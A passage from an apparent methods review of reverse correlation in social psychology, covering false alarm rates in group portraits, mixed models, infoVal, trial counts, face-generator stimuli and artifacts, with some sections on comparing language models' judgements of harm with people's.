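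Now suppose 100 judges rate both group portraits, and the difference between each judge's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point. A standard test accounts only for variation among the judges, so its standard error is 1/√100 = 0.1, and any difference above about 0.2 points counts as significant. But the difference between the average ratings has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22 points across repetitions of the study, so the test gives a significant result 38 per cent of the time instead of 5.

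Recruiting more judges raises the false alarm rate, because they measure the accidental difference more precisely. The rate would be 17 per cent with 25 judges and 63 per cent with 400.

*Introducing the brief reverse correlation* (Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt, 2024) cites an estimate by Cone and colleagues that about 66 per cent of past studies might have inflated false alarm rates. The inflation depends on how much the producers vary and how many there are, and a large real difference would survive a better test, so the estimate does not mean that two-thirds of the findings are false. Schmitz and colleagues thought it very likely that the field has replication problems, but in 2024 they knew of no published reports of any.

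### Putting the producers back into the test

The most direct remedy is to have judges rate each producer's own portrait and to analyse the ratings with a *mixed model*. In its simplest form, this treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + effect of group + producer's deviation + judge's deviation + error

The model estimates how much producers and judges vary, and tests the effect of group against both. In the example, the standard error would be at least 0.2 points, so only a difference of about 0.4 or more would be significant. Adding producers could reduce the standard error below 0.2, but adding judges could not.

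This remedy relies on individual portraits, which are much noisier, so each producer has to do many trials, and people lose interest in long sessions. Schmitz and colleagues developed their "brief" method, which shows 12 or 20 faces at a time instead of two, largely to get clearer individual portraits. The analysis also requires compromises, because a mixed model that allows for every possible kind of variation may lose statistical power or fail to produce an estimate.

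Some researchers instead average small subgroups of producers. In the example, subgroups of ten would give five portraits per condition, each clearer than an individual's, and the differences among the five would show how much the producers vary. But five is a small sample, and an averaged portrait cannot be related to one person's attitudes. The Dutch study of prejudice was one of the few earlier studies to analyse individual portraits.

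Some researchers still use group images. *The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations*, a set of studies about how people living abroad picture the locals, acknowledges the problem but argues that chance is an unlikely explanation for its results. The researchers measured how similar the group images were, pixel by pixel, and checked whether the similarities fitted both their predictions and the judges' ratings. The similarities fitted in the first and third studies and in all the studies combined, but less so in the second.

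The match with the ratings does little to answer Cone and colleagues' objection. If an accident of sampling makes one portrait look friendlier, its pixels will differ from the other portrait's, and judges will correctly rate it as friendlier. Agreement with predictions is better evidence, particularly if the predictions cover the similarities among several images, which chance is less likely to reproduce. Combining studies helps more if each recruited new producers, because the same accident is unlikely to happen repeatedly. Even so, a few studies with one portrait per group give only a few independent comparisons.

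Elderkin and Todd (2026) followed the stricter approach in *De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations*, which studied how non-autistic students picture autistic people. Each of 527 producers did 400 trials, choosing faces that looked more like an autistic man, an autistic woman, or a "neurotypical" (non-autistic) man or woman. They made a group portrait for each of the four conditions, but only as an illustration. The individual portraits were rated by 573 judges, about 50 each, and the mixed models allowed for variation among both portraits and judges.

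The portraits of autistic people scored 14 points lower than the others on a scale from 0 (an ape-like ancestor) to 100 (a modern human). The test of this difference had about 514 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information it used. That is close to the number of portraits and far below the roughly 7,500 ratings, which is appropriate for a question about producers. The difference was about 20 times its standard error, so chance differences in who was in each condition are unlikely to explain it.

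Keeping the portraits separate also let Elderkin and Todd compare them with the producers' opinions, which they could not have done with only four group portraits. Producers who rated their assigned group as more feminine tended to make more feminine portraits, with a correlation of 0.38. There was no correlation for the ape-to-human scale, and the correlation for a childlike-to-adult scale was −0.28. Elderkin and Todd suggest that calling a face youthful is a compliment, but calling someone's character childlike is not.

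### What to compare a model with

infoVal deals with a problem that is common in people, who get bored and click at random. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, a researcher already knows that it is not tossing a coin. What matters is which rule it follows, and infoVal does not show that. Brinkman and colleagues' simulated participants chose the brighter pattern and had no concept of a face, yet all of them passed even when half of their answers were random. A model that picked the brighter face whenever someone asked which was more trustworthy would pass just as easily.

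A deterministic model can also fail. For example, if it accepts both light and dark lines, they cancel out and leave a blank average. The score detects a consistent bias toward some direction in the feature space, whatever its cause.

A researcher can also collect far more answers from a model than from a person, which makes a pass less informative. Let a be the length of the observer's true average in units of σ. For m independent features, and as long as leftover noise makes up most of the image's length,

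infoVal ≈ a²T/√(2m)

With 4,092 features, a perfectly consistent linear observer (a = 0.80) scores about 7 after 1,000 trials. An observer who responds at random on 90 per cent of the trials (a = 0.08) scores only 0.07 after 1,000 trials, but about 7 after 100,000. Given enough trials, even a slight preference for brighter images would be highly significant.

A common alternative is to shuffle the model's answers among the trials and recompute the average many times. This keeps the number of "yes" answers the same, which makes it a fairer test than coin-tossing for a model that answers "yes" on almost every trial. But shuffling breaks every connection between the noise and the answers, including any connection with brightness, so the model that picks brighter faces would still pass the test.

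A more informative test changes only the concept and keeps the model, stimuli and task the same. An experimenter could show a model pairs of requests and ask which request in each pair is more harmful, then ask which is more formal. The experimenter would then swap the "harmful" and "formal" answers for a random subset of the pairs, recompute the two templates and measure the distance between them, repeating this many times. If the real distance is greater than almost all of the distances from swapped answers, the model's template depends on which concept the question names.

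Brinkman and colleagues made a similar comparison when they validated infoVal. They divided each portrait's average distance from portraits of the other sex by its average distance from portraits of the same sex. A ratio above 1 means the portrait is closer to others made under the same instruction. If every participant had chosen the brighter face under both instructions, their portraits could all have passed infoVal, but the ratios would have been about 1.

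The comparison should include closely related concepts as well as unrelated ones. Suppose people judge harm with a weight of 0.8 on danger and 0.6 on alarming wording, while a model's weights are 0.6 and 0.8. Multiplying the matching weights and adding the results gives 0.96, close to the 1 that would mean the two templates point in the same direction. But if the model also uses weights of 0.6 and 0.8 to decide which request is more *dramatic*, it may have no separate template for harm. Comparing harm only with an unrelated concept, such as "formal", would probably not have revealed this.

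People's templates differ from one another, and a model's template may change when the experimenter rewords the question. A difference between the model's template and people's is therefore convincing only if it is larger than the usual distance between one person's template and the rest, and larger than the distance between the model's own templates under different wordings. The templates should also rest on similar amounts of data, because the noise in a person's shorter session could be mistaken for a disagreement.

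The error that Cone and colleagues identified can occur here too. Running one model 500 times measures that model precisely, much as 400 judges measure one portrait precisely, but it still samples only one producer. A claim about language models in general needs a sample of different models.

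## How many judgements a template costs

A classification image gets closer to the observer's template with more trials, at a rate that depends mainly on the number of features.

### A formula for the number of trials

Suppose a linear observer judges stimuli with m independent features, and answers at random on a share p of the T trials. In units of σ, the averaged noise has a length of a = 0.80 × (1 − p) along the template, and leftover noise with a squared length of about (m − 1)/T in the other m − 1 directions. The squared correlation between the estimate and the true template is the share of the total squared length that lies along the template:

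squared correlation ≈ a² / (a² + (m − 1)/T), where a² = (2/π)(1 − p)²

Correlation here means agreement in direction, with 1 for two templates that point the same way.

The correlation reaches about 0.7 (a squared correlation of one half) when T = (m − 1)/a². For an observer who never answers at random, that is 1.57 trials per feature. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with 50,176 features, takes about 79,000 trials, and a grid of 32 by 32 squares, with 1,024 features, takes about 1,600. If half of the answers are random, both trial counts quadruple. A correlation of 0.9 takes a bit more than four times as many trials as one of 0.7.

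Smooth templates need fewer trials because they have fewer independent parts. Suppose the observer's weights on the 50,176 pixels hardly change within any block of 7 by 7 pixels. The researcher can then average each block and estimate only 1,024 numbers, so 1,600 trials give the accuracy that would otherwise take 79,000. But if the template contains finer detail, such as a thin line, the averaging erases it.

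The squared correlation is also the estimate's *reliability*, the expected correlation between two estimates of the same template from separate data. A researcher can therefore measure accuracy without knowing the true template by collecting two sets of answers to different noise, estimating the template from each, and correlating the two estimates.

### From 20,000 trials to 300

The people who saw an S in white noise each completed 20,000 trials with images of 2,500 pixels. By the formula, a perfectly consistent linear observer would reach a correlation of 0.91, and one who answered half the trials at random would reach 0.75. Roop and colleagues mention another experiment with 11,400 trials, and reanalyse one in which five people each looked for faces in about 10,500 noise images. Such experiments can take weeks per person, so they usually have fewer than five participants.

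A base image lowers the number of judgements needed, though not always by much. In *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments*, Duwell and Greenberg (2026) say that vision research usually requires 5,000 to 10,000 trials. In *Individual differences in classification images of Mooney faces*, which used two-tone pictures of faces, each participant did 4,000 trials, split across eight base images and two sessions, so each classification image was computed from 250 trials. *Combining GAN with reverse correlation to construct personalized facial expressions* describes an experiment by Jack and colleagues in which 30 people sorted 4,800 random facial animations by emotion.

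Social psychologists typically use 300 to 1,000 trials. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* used 300, in which participants chose the more compassionate face. *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens* used 400, in which they chose the face that looked more like an immigrant or a citizen.

These numbers look far too small for the usual striped noise, which has 4,092 features. If a template used all of them equally, the estimate from even a perfectly consistent observer would have a correlation with the true template of only 0.21 after 300 trials and 0.37 after 1,000. The portraits are recognisable partly because the base image is already a face, and partly because people probably rely on broad features. The three broadest of the five scales contain only 252 of the 4,092 features. If the template lies entirely within those 252 and the researcher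 discards the rest, about 400 trials are enough for a correlation of 0.7.

Averaging over many producers also helps, but only up to a point if they all see the same noise patterns, as they often do. Averaging removes the effect of random clicking, but the portrait is still a weighted sum of the patterns people saw. With 300 patterns and a template of 4,092 equally important features, the correlation between the portrait and the template could not exceed about 0.27, however many people took part. Giving each producer new noise patterns would remove this limit.

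In *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies* (2013), Lick, Carpinella and colleagues tested how image quality changes with the number of trials. They showed 36 students 700 pairs of noisy images of bodies, seen from behind with arms outstretched, and asked which body in each pair looked more like a woman's. For each student's first 100, 300, 500 and 700 trials, they averaged the chosen images into a "female" body and the rejected ones into a "not-female" body. Online judges each rated the images from one of these four trial counts, and 369 judges finished.

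| Trials | "Female" bodies judged female | "Not-female" bodies judged male | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 74% | 0.64 |
| 300 | 63% | 80% | 0.97 |
| 500 | 65% | 80% | 0.99 |
| 700 | 65% | 82% | 1.04 |

Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well the judges told the two kinds of body apart, where zero means they did no better than guessing. It rose significantly between 100 and 300 trials but not beyond 300, and Lick and colleagues suggest 300 may be the best balance for this task. They warn against applying the number to faces, which vary in more ways than the outline of a body.

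The levelling off is sharper than the formula predicts. A low correlation grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so going from 300 to 700 trials should raise it by up to half, but sensitivity rose by only 7 per cent. The students may have been getting tired, or the judges may have needed only a rough outline. We cannot distinguish these explanations with this design.

### When extra trials do harm

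If a share p of T trials get random answers, the whole set is only as informative as (1 − p)² × T perfectly consistent trials, so random answers do more damage than their number suggests. For example, someone who concentrates for 150 trials and then clicks at random gives 150 useful trials if they stop there, but the equivalent of only 75 if they continue to 300, and 45 if they continue to 500. More trials improve the estimate only if the share of attentive answers among them is more than half of the share so far.

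Brinkman and colleagues make the same argument with infoVal, the score that compares an image's length with what random answers would produce. In their simulations, the chance of detecting a signal that covered a quarter of the image was almost 100 per cent with 300 trials and half the answers random. With 500 trials and three-quarters of the answers random, it was 74 per cent. More trials help if the share of random answers stays the same. When the signal covered the whole image and half the answers were random, the detection rate was 33 per cent after 100 trials, 79 per cent after 300 and 98 per cent after 500.

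Their real participants took an average of 34 minutes to complete 1,000 trials. Most scored between 3 and 4, which in the simulations corresponds to 50 to 75 per cent random answers, so their 1,000 answers held about as much information as 60 to 250 consistent ones. People who had not reached 1.96 by trial 500 generally did not reach it later, while those who had kept improving. Brinkman and colleagues recommend at least 500 trials, but for online studies they would rather recruit more people than go far beyond that.

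### More faces per trial

The brief method of Schmitz and colleagues saves trials by getting more information from each answer. It shows 12 or 20 noisy faces at once, and the participant picks the best. The best of 12 is likely to resemble the template more than the better of 2. For a perfect linear observer, the chosen pattern lies 0.80σ along the template with 2 faces, about 1.65σ with 12 and 1.88σ with 20. Because this distance, a, is squared in the formula, a trial with 12 faces is worth about 4.3 ordinary trials, and one with 20 is worth about 5.6.

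In the first experiment, 66 Americans each saw 720 faces, as 360 pairs, 60 sets of twelve or 36 sets of twenty, and chose the most Chinese-looking face from each pair or set. The pairs took 10.8 minutes on average, and the larger sets took 5.7. Seventy judges then rated the individual portraits on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 3.13 for pairs and 3.39 for larger sets, which was not a significant difference. So the brief method, which uses the larger sets, produced similarly rated portraits in about half the time.

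The second experiment had 300 producers and 252 judges, and compared the methods in three ways:

| Held equal | Rating, pairs | Rating, 12 or 20 faces | infoVal, pairs | infoVal, 12 or 20 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (5 and 10 minutes) | 2.28 | 2.81 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| Trials (90 and 167) | 2.15 | 2.75 | 0.54 | 1.07 |
| Faces seen (about 1,050) | 2.31 | 2.64 | 1.22 | 0.80 |

The judges preferred the brief method's portraits in every comparison. InfoVal was higher for the brief method when the number of trials was equal, but higher for pairs when the number of faces was equal. The formula predicts this reversal, because a set of twelve is equivalent to 4.3 pairs but uses as many faces as six. For equal numbers of trials, InfoVal should also have at least quadrupled, but it only doubled, so people evidently do not compare twelve faces as carefully as two. Sets of twenty faces were not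 clearly better than sets of twelve.

Schmitz and colleagues suggest that the judges and infoVal may be sensitive to different features. Most of the measurable signal could be in the jaw, for example, while the judges look at the eyes. All the average infoVal scores were below 1.96, so even the better individual portraits were weak. In the first experiment, the faces were also shrunk from 512 to 150 pixels across to fit on the screen, which makes fine detail harder to see.

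### Assuming that the template is simple

Roop and colleagues keep the ordinary task but analyse the answers with *compressive sensing*, which assumes that the template is a combination of a few simple patterns. They describe each noise image as a sum of cosine waves, average the strength of each wave over the "yes" and "no" trials, set all but the strongest waves to zero and turn the result back into a picture. For a simulated observer looking for an S, keeping 64 of the 2,500 waves worked best. With 1,000 answers, this was as accurate as ordinary averaging with 10,000.

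The tenfold saving comes from simulations. The evidence from people supports the method but is more modest. Roop and colleagues used each estimated template to predict answers left out of the analysis. For all five people looking for faces, compressive sensing predicted these answers better than ordinary averaging did. The largest gain was from 56 to 61 per cent correct, where guessing would give 50.

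A single dot is a difficult template for compressive sensing because it takes a very large number of waves to make one. An older method that also favours simple templates did better in that simulation.

Other researchers simplify the stimuli instead. *Sparse Stimulus Generation Improves Reverse Correlation Efficiency and Interpretability* builds each stimulus from a few patterns, which also makes it easier for participants to interpret. In a simulation and two experiments with people, this method outperformed ordinary reverse correlation, and it outperformed compressive sensing in most conditions. Duwell and Greenberg (2025) report in *Psychophysical Reverse Correlation Experiments are Accelerated via Novel Tailored Noise Generation* that tailored noise also speeds up these experiments.

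### Breeding the noise

A *genetic algorithm* uses earlier answers to decide what to show next. It starts with random stimuli, and the participant picks those that best fit the concept. The algorithm mixes the features of the chosen stimuli, adds small random changes (mutations) and presents the results for another choice. Later trials therefore mostly show stimuli that already resemble the target.

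Binetti, Roubtsova and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic algorithms reveal profound individual differences in emotion recognition*, used a genetic algorithm to find out how people think happiness, sadness, anger and fear look. A computer-generated face could vary in 149 ways, such as how far the corners of the lips rise. On each of 11 trials, a participant saw ten faces, selected any that matched the emotion and marked the best. The selections stopped becoming more alike within seven trials, or about five minutes, which made testing 336 people on all four emotions practical. Participants' average ratings of their final faces were between 5.4 and 5.8 out of 7.

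An algorithm like this can settle on a feature by accident. If an early favourite has a raised eyebrow, its descendants may inherit it even though the participant never cared about eyebrows. Binetti and colleagues therefore simulated people who all wanted the same face, and measured how much the resulting faces differed. They found that 94 per cent of the differences between real participants' faces were larger than the simulated average. This is a lenient test, since about half of purely accidental differences would also exceed their own average, but 94 per cent is well above half. The faces also helped to predict behaviour in a separate task, where 35 of the participants were worse at naming an emotion when the face they saw was very unlike the one they had bred.

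The same approach works with pairs. In *Subjectivity and complexity of facial attractiveness*, 95 volunteers bred attractive faces through 280 choices in about 25 minutes. Maiello, Storrs and colleagues (2022) bred images of plain noise instead of faces in *A genetic algorithm to uncover internal representations in biological and artificial brains*. They report that this was faster than averaging, gave sharper pictures and could separate competing templates. They propose using the same stimuli and procedure for people and neural networks.

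However, breeding finds an example that the observer prefers, rather than measuring how much each feature counts, as averaging does. After the first generation, the stimuli depend on earlier answers, so the proof that averaging recovers a linear observer's weights no longer applies. A linear observer would have no favourite example, because more of a positively weighted feature is always better. The algorithm would push that feature to whatever limit the experimenter had set.

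### Drawing stimuli from a face generator

In *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022) replaced the noisy images with realistic ones. They used StyleGAN2, a neural network that turns a list of 9,216 numbers into a picture of a face. They found the numbers that reproduce each of 2,484 photographs of people with neutral expressions. To make a stimulus, they averaged the numbers for ten randomly chosen faces and added a little random noise. Participants saw 300 such faces one at a time and called each one trustworthy, untrustworthy or neither.

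The analysis is again a difference between averages. If A is the average of the numbers for the "trustworthy" faces, B for the "untrustworthy" ones and N for the "neither" ones, then

portrait = N + C × (A − B)

where C sets the strength. Positive values give a more trustworthy face and negative values a less trustworthy one. The results become easy to see at about 4 in either direction, and beyond 8 the pictures start to break down.

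The first test had 11 participants, who received $5 each. One was left out for calling every face trustworthy. Five others judged masculinity instead of trustworthiness, and their results were more alike, with average correlations of 0.82 to 0.84 at the two extremes, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for trustworthiness. This fits other evidence that people agree more about which faces look masculine than about which look trustworthy. The study did not check whether participants responded more strongly to their own portraits than to other people's, which Albohn and colleagues call a critical missing step.

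Later studies use the method on a larger scale. *Individualized models of social judgments and context-dependent representations* (2025) reports reliable results for individuals. In *Hyper-realistic reverse correlation of mental illness representations*, Munupatrula, Albohn and colleagues (2026) gave 420 people a description of one of four mental illnesses and asked them whether each of 300 faces looked like that of someone with the illness. The resulting portraits looked less healthy, trustworthy and attractive, and more masculine. Their differences were not systematically related to how much stigma participants expressed in a questionnaire.

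Three hundred answers cannot determine 9,216 independent numbers. By the formula, the correlation would be at most about 0.14. The method depends on real faces varying in far fewer than 9,216 ways, and on the generator turning almost any moderate set of numbers into a plausible face. But the generator also makes leftover noise harder to notice, because the noise can look like a slightly longer nose instead of the static in an ordinary classification image. The numbers also vary together, and the procedure does not correct for this, so features that the participant ignored can enter the portrait.

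### What the savings give up

Most of these methods need fewer trials because they exclude some templates in advance. Smoothing excludes fine detail, compressive sensing excludes templates made of many waves, and the face generator excludes anything that is not a face. *Generative models for visualizing idiosyncratic impressions* (Todorov, Uddenberg and Albohn, 2023) describes the variation in the stimuli as the most important constraint on data-driven methods of this kind. If nobody has the excluded templates, excluding them does no harm. If someone does have one, the method returns the closest template it can produce, and nothing in the picture shows that the real one was different.

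The brief method is one exception, because it mostly gets more from each answer. Another is *whitening*, which removes accidental correlations between features from the set of stimuli before the experiment starts. *Sampling Enhanced Reverse Correlation for the Reconstruction of Latent Representations* reports that this improves efficiency by more than 85 per cent for a given accuracy. Whitening does not exclude any template, but removing the correlations completely takes at least as many stimuli as features. It should also help less with people than with a consistent model, because much of the error in people's templates comes from their random answers.

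For a concept such as harm, describing each request by a short list of attributes requires the fewest judgements. With 20 independent attributes and a perfectly consistent observer, 30 trials are enough for a correlation of 0.7 between the estimated and true templates, and about 280 for 0.95. But the experiment cannot detect a model's reaction to anything that is not on the list, such as a particular spelling.

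### The price of comparing a model with people

An experimenter can keep adding trials for a model until its template is as accurate as necessary. Human judgements are the bottleneck, because people get bored and have to be paid. Suppose 100 people each see 300 pairs of short requests that vary in 20 attributes, and choose the more harmful request in each pair. At 15 seconds a pair, a session takes 75 minutes. Schmitz and colleagues paid £5 an hour, and *Expression perceptive fields explain individual differences in the recognition of facial emotions* gives a rate of £7.50. At the higher rate, the 100 sessions would cost about £940, plus the recruitment platform's fees.

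The model's cost depends on how much it writes, because providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If each pair takes 500 tokens to read, at an assumed $5 per million, and the model replies with a single word, one session of 300 pairs costs about 75 cents and all 30,000 pairs cost about $75. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, at an assumed $25 per million, a session costs about $16 and the full set nearly $1,600, which is more than the people cost.

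There is little reason to run the full set, though. If half of a person's answers are effectively random, 300 trials give an estimate that correlates at 0.85 with that person's true template. For a consistent model, the correlation is 0.95. Even if the person and the model had identical true templates, their estimates would correlate at only about 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81, assuming they judged separate random sets of requests. Giving the model 30,000 trials would raise this to 0.85 at most. To correct for this noise, researchers usually divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This requires measuring reliability for the people as well as for the model.

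Pooling the 100 people's trials would give a very accurate average template, but it would hide the range of human templates, which the model's template should be compared with. Estimating that range requires enough trials from each person.

Researchers can make better use of people's time by choosing some stimuli deliberately. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) describes a review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte of experiments that use stimuli for which competing models make different predictions. After a first round with random requests, an experimenter could show people mainly pairs for which the model's estimated template and the average human template predict opposite choices. A few dozen such pairs might be enough to establish whether the difference is real, but they would test only the two templates from the first round.

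## Features that the method itself puts into the picture

Some features of a classification image, called *artifacts*, come from the procedure rather than the producer. Unlike leftover noise, they do not fade as trials accumulate. Tests against random answers miss many artifacts, because the procedure can distort the result even when the producer answers consistently.

### The base image

Because every portrait contains the base image, all portraits made from one base look alike. In *Investigation of gender bias in the mental imagery of faces* (2023), Kunst, Juettemeier and colleagues asked 115 American students to choose the faces that looked most like a person and then, in separate tasks, like a woman and like a man. Pixel by pixel, the portraits of a person and a woman correlated at 0.89, and those of a person and a man at 0.87. When the researchers subtracted the base image, the correlations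 fell to 0.07 and 0.01. Each task had only 150 trials, so noise pulls these two figures towards zero, but the base clearly accounted for most of the original similarity.

Kunst and colleagues ran this follow-up study to check a surprising result. They had expected people to picture a typical "person" as a man, and had asked 645 students in six countries to choose the more typical-looking person in each of 300 pairs. Face-classifying software labelled the vast majority of the resulting portraits female, and human judges also tended to see them as female. The base image, a blend of an average man and an average woman, might have caused this, since blending softens the jaw. But judges who saw the base with the original noise patterns rated it slightly male. The follow-up also used the same base for all three tasks, so a female-looking base would have affected all three portraits, yet the "person"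 portrait was still closer to the "woman" portrait than to the "man" portrait.

The result remains tentative. The average infoVal was 0.65 in the first study and about 0.6 in the second, so most individual portraits were hard to tell from ones produced by random choices. In the follow-up, the difference came almost entirely from the female participants.

The base face also limits what the noise can change. *Visualising mental representations* reports that this kind of noise produces an accurate portrait of a particular person only when the base resembles that person. Kunst and colleagues used a White base face in all six countries, so the resulting images may show how participants picture a typical White person.

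One control is to repeat the study with another base, as Schmitz and colleagues did in their second experiment. Another is to simulate producers who choose at random and process their portraits in the same way. Any features those portraits share come from the procedure.

### Noise and contrast

The usual striped noise is made of square patches, and their edges can show up in the portrait. A newer kind uses Gabor patches, whose stripes fade out towards the edges, so they leave no square edges. When *Visualising mental representations* appeared, nobody had tested which kind worked better overall.

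A feature that appears with only one kind of noise might be an artifact. It might also be real, because people may weight a feature differently depending on the noise around it, as Neri's participants did with horizontal stripes. Repeating a study with different noise can therefore show that a feature is robust, but not finding the feature again doesn't establish that it was an artifact.

Stretching each portrait's contrast separately can also hide real differences, even once the leftover noise has faded. If one producer always picks the face with lighter cheeks and another does so on 55 per cent of trials, their stretched portraits are identical.

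Using one scale for everyone avoids this, but someone has to choose the scale. In their first experiment, Schmitz and colleagues looked for scales that made the noise seem equally strong, setting them separately for each task and for individual and group portraits. In their second, they stretched each portrait automatically, which they call suboptimal but less arbitrary. A difference in ratings is more convincing if it appears with both methods.

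### The comparison category

Some researchers treat the average of the rejected noise patterns, which is just the negative of the chosen average, as a portrait of the contrasting group. In a 2017 study of American welfare recipients, for example, Brown-Iannuzzi and colleagues made the portrait of a non-recipient from the images that participants had not selected.

The two portraits in such a pair must be opposites on every feature, including accidental ones, even though nobody in the study picked a face because it looked like a non-recipient. If the "recipient" has a slight frown by chance, the "non-recipient" has a slight smile, and judges see twice the difference.

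Lei and Bodenhausen (2017), in *Racial Assumptions Color the Mental Representation of Social Class*, raised two other objections to the comparison. "Non-welfare-recipients" is a very mixed category, and the word "welfare" already has racial connotations in American politics. They instead asked 107 students to choose faces that looked poor, middle-income or rich, with each student assigned to one category. The base image was biracial. They had selected students with either high or low scores on a questionnaire about contempt for the poor, and they made one group portrait for each combination. Then 84 judges rated how stereotypically Black each portrait looked, from 1 to 6:

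| Producers | Poor | Middle income | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| More prejudiced against the poor | 3.11 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Less prejudiced against the poor | 2.83 | 2.54 | 2.15 |

The more prejudiced students set the poor apart from everyone else, while the less prejudiced ones set the rich apart. A study with only "poor" and "not poor" portraits would not have shown this. But each cell is a single group portrait, so the differences may partly reflect which students happened to be in each group.

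In *Reverse Correlating Social Face Perception*, Dotsch and Todorov also used separate conditions for trustworthy, untrustworthy, dominant and submissive faces. Separate conditions let researchers check whether people's idea of an untrustworthy face is the reverse of their idea of a trustworthy one. They don't remove every contrast, because someone looking for a poor face may silently compare it with a rich one.

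### Averages that match nobody

A group portrait can show a combination of features that no single producer had in mind. In *Picture a scientist* (2025), 20 producers chose faces that looked like a scientist, and judges saw the resulting images as White, male and socially inept. The average of the producers' choices could have all these qualities even if some producers chose faces for looking male and others for looking awkward.

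Averaging across people is more likely to mislead when they disagree about a concept. Albohn and colleagues had 99 people rate 120 photographs. Shared opinion accounted for about 60 per cent of the reliable variance in ratings of masculinity and femininity, but less than 4 per cent in ratings of trustworthiness. A group's average image of a trustworthy face may therefore resemble few people's own idea of one.

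Group portraits also look more convincing than individual ones. In Schmitz and colleagues' second experiment, judges rated the group portraits of a Chinese-looking face at 4.65 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, and the individual portraits at 2.53. The group portraits are made from far more data, so they should be clearer. But this doesn't show that the producers agreed, because averaging removes individual differences along with the noise.

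Researchers can check for disagreement by grouping similar individual portraits before averaging them. Martinez and Todorov did this in a 2022 study of how people picture immigrants without legal status. People who thought more of these immigrants lived in their neighbourhood produced less threatening faces on average.

### What the judges respond to

Judges may base their ratings of character on how dark or blurry a portrait is. If producers consistently chose darker faces, darkness is a real part of their template, but it would be a mistake to conclude from judges' ratings that the producers also pictured someone hostile or lazy.

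Lei and Bodenhausen's ratings allow a partial check. The more prejudiced students' middle-income and rich portraits looked about equally dark-skinned, at 2.57 and 2.62. Judges still rated the rich face much friendlier than the middle-income one (4.62 against 3.33) and better groomed (4.68 against 3.03), so skin tone cannot explain those differences. The poor portrait, however, looked both darker and less friendly than the other two, and the ratings don't show whether its darker skin made it look less friendly. Researchers could test this by equalising the portraits' brightness and contrast and collecting new ratings.

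Kunst and colleagues tested a similar explanation for their female-looking faces, and found that contrast did not explain the result. Women's faces tend to have more contrast between the skin and features such as the eyes, so if participants had picked whichever face was clearer, the software might have labelled the result female. But portraits with more contrast scored lower on resemblance to both the average woman and the average man, and by similar amounts.

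Ratings also depend on the other images that judges see, as Brinkman and colleagues warned. In *The impact of image order and respondent instructions on subjective image ratings*, Arteaga (2025) reports an experiment by the polling company YouGov in which the order of the images and the presence of instructions significantly changed people's ratings, but whether the faces were smiling did not.

Schmitz and colleagues' judges rated dozens of noisy individual portraits before they reached the group portraits, so some of the gap between 2.53 and 4.65 may reflect the contrast between the two kinds. Showing each judge only one portrait would prevent this, but it requires many more judges. An option that needs fewer judges is to randomise the order of the whole set and include portraits from simulated random choices, which give a baseline for the ratings.

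### Measuring instead of judging

One way to evaluate portraits without judges is to compare them directly. Imhoff and Dotsch (2013) had German participants make portraits of themselves, a German and a European, and correlated the pixels. The self-portraits and the German portraits each helped to explain the European ones, which suggests that people drew on their images of themselves and of Germans when picturing a European. Such comparisons should use the noise alone, since the shared base image makes any two portraits look similar.

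In *Reverse correlation images and real faces*, Ueda (2025) used a face-recognition network to measure how closely people's portraits resembled a real face. Participants memorised the face, then repeatedly chose the noisy face that looked more like it, and their choices produced the portraits. Similarity stabilised after about 200 trials but varied considerably between people and between faces. A group's portrait resembled the face the group had memorised more than another group's portrait did, but the network could not always identify which face a group had memorised.

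Stability is a weak test because what the base image contributes is stable too. Identifying the right face among several is a much more demanding test, but researchers can use it only when they know what the producer was trying to picture. They know this for a memorised face, but not for a concept such as trustworthiness.

Software's judgments can also differ from people's. In Kunst and colleagues' first study, human ratings of how female a portrait looked correlated at only 0.22 with the software's choice of "man" or "woman". The software correctly classified every noisy version of the average man and the average woman, but those were much easier to classify. It never labelled a portrait gender-neutral, even though most of the portraits contained little detectable signal. Neural networks can respond oddly to noise, so they need the same baseline of random-choice portraits as human judges.

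### Realistic faces from random answers

Albohn and colleagues' method, which builds portraits with a face generator, turns even random answers into a lifelike face. Suppose someone tosses a coin to call 150 faces trustworthy and 150 untrustworthy. The difference between the two averages will be about √(1/150 + 1/150) = 0.115 times the typical difference between one stimulus and the average stimulus. At the method's highest useful setting, the researcher multiplies this by 8, which gives 0.92. The "trustworthy" face would differ from the neutral starting point about as much as an ordinary stimulus differs from the average, so it would look like a real person with a distinctive appearance.

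More trials would shrink that accidental difference, but other effects of the generator would remain. The generator was trained on photographs in which smiles were very common. When Albohn and colleagues tested stimuli with too many smiling faces, the faces in the resulting portraits also smiled too much. They therefore built their stimuli from neutral photographs. Even so, the most trustworthy portraits had broad, toothy smiles.

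Participants may have preferred faces with a hint of a smile, which the multiplication then exaggerated. But changing any of the generator's numbers tends to change several visible features at once, so the smile may instead have accompanied another feature they preferred. Nobody saw a toothy smile during the task, so the teeth in the portrait are not good evidence that anyone pictured them. Researchers could test whether the smile itself matters by showing people new faces that differ only in the smile.

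### Does the method get around self-presentation?

Psychologists often use reverse correlation because they think people cannot control their answers as easily as they can on a questionnaire. To find out whether direct questions would have led to different conclusions, Axt, Siemers and colleagues (2023), in *The Mind's "Aye"?*, converted 32 reverse correlation studies of real social groups into questionnaires. In one of the original studies, judges had rated the portrait of a liberal as happier than that of a conservative, so Axt and colleagues asked people how happy the typical liberal and the typical conservative are. They converted 148 comparisons this way and collected answers from 3,441 people. Only 13 per cent of the original studies had included a similar question.

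Reverse correlation and questionnaires led to the same conclusion in 82 of the 148 comparisons (55 per cent). The sizes of their effects were uncorrelated (−0.06), although the correlation rose to 0.21 without two unusual papers. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.39 in the original reverse correlation studies and 0.24 in the questionnaires. But 91 per cent of the original studies used group portraits, which exaggerate effects.

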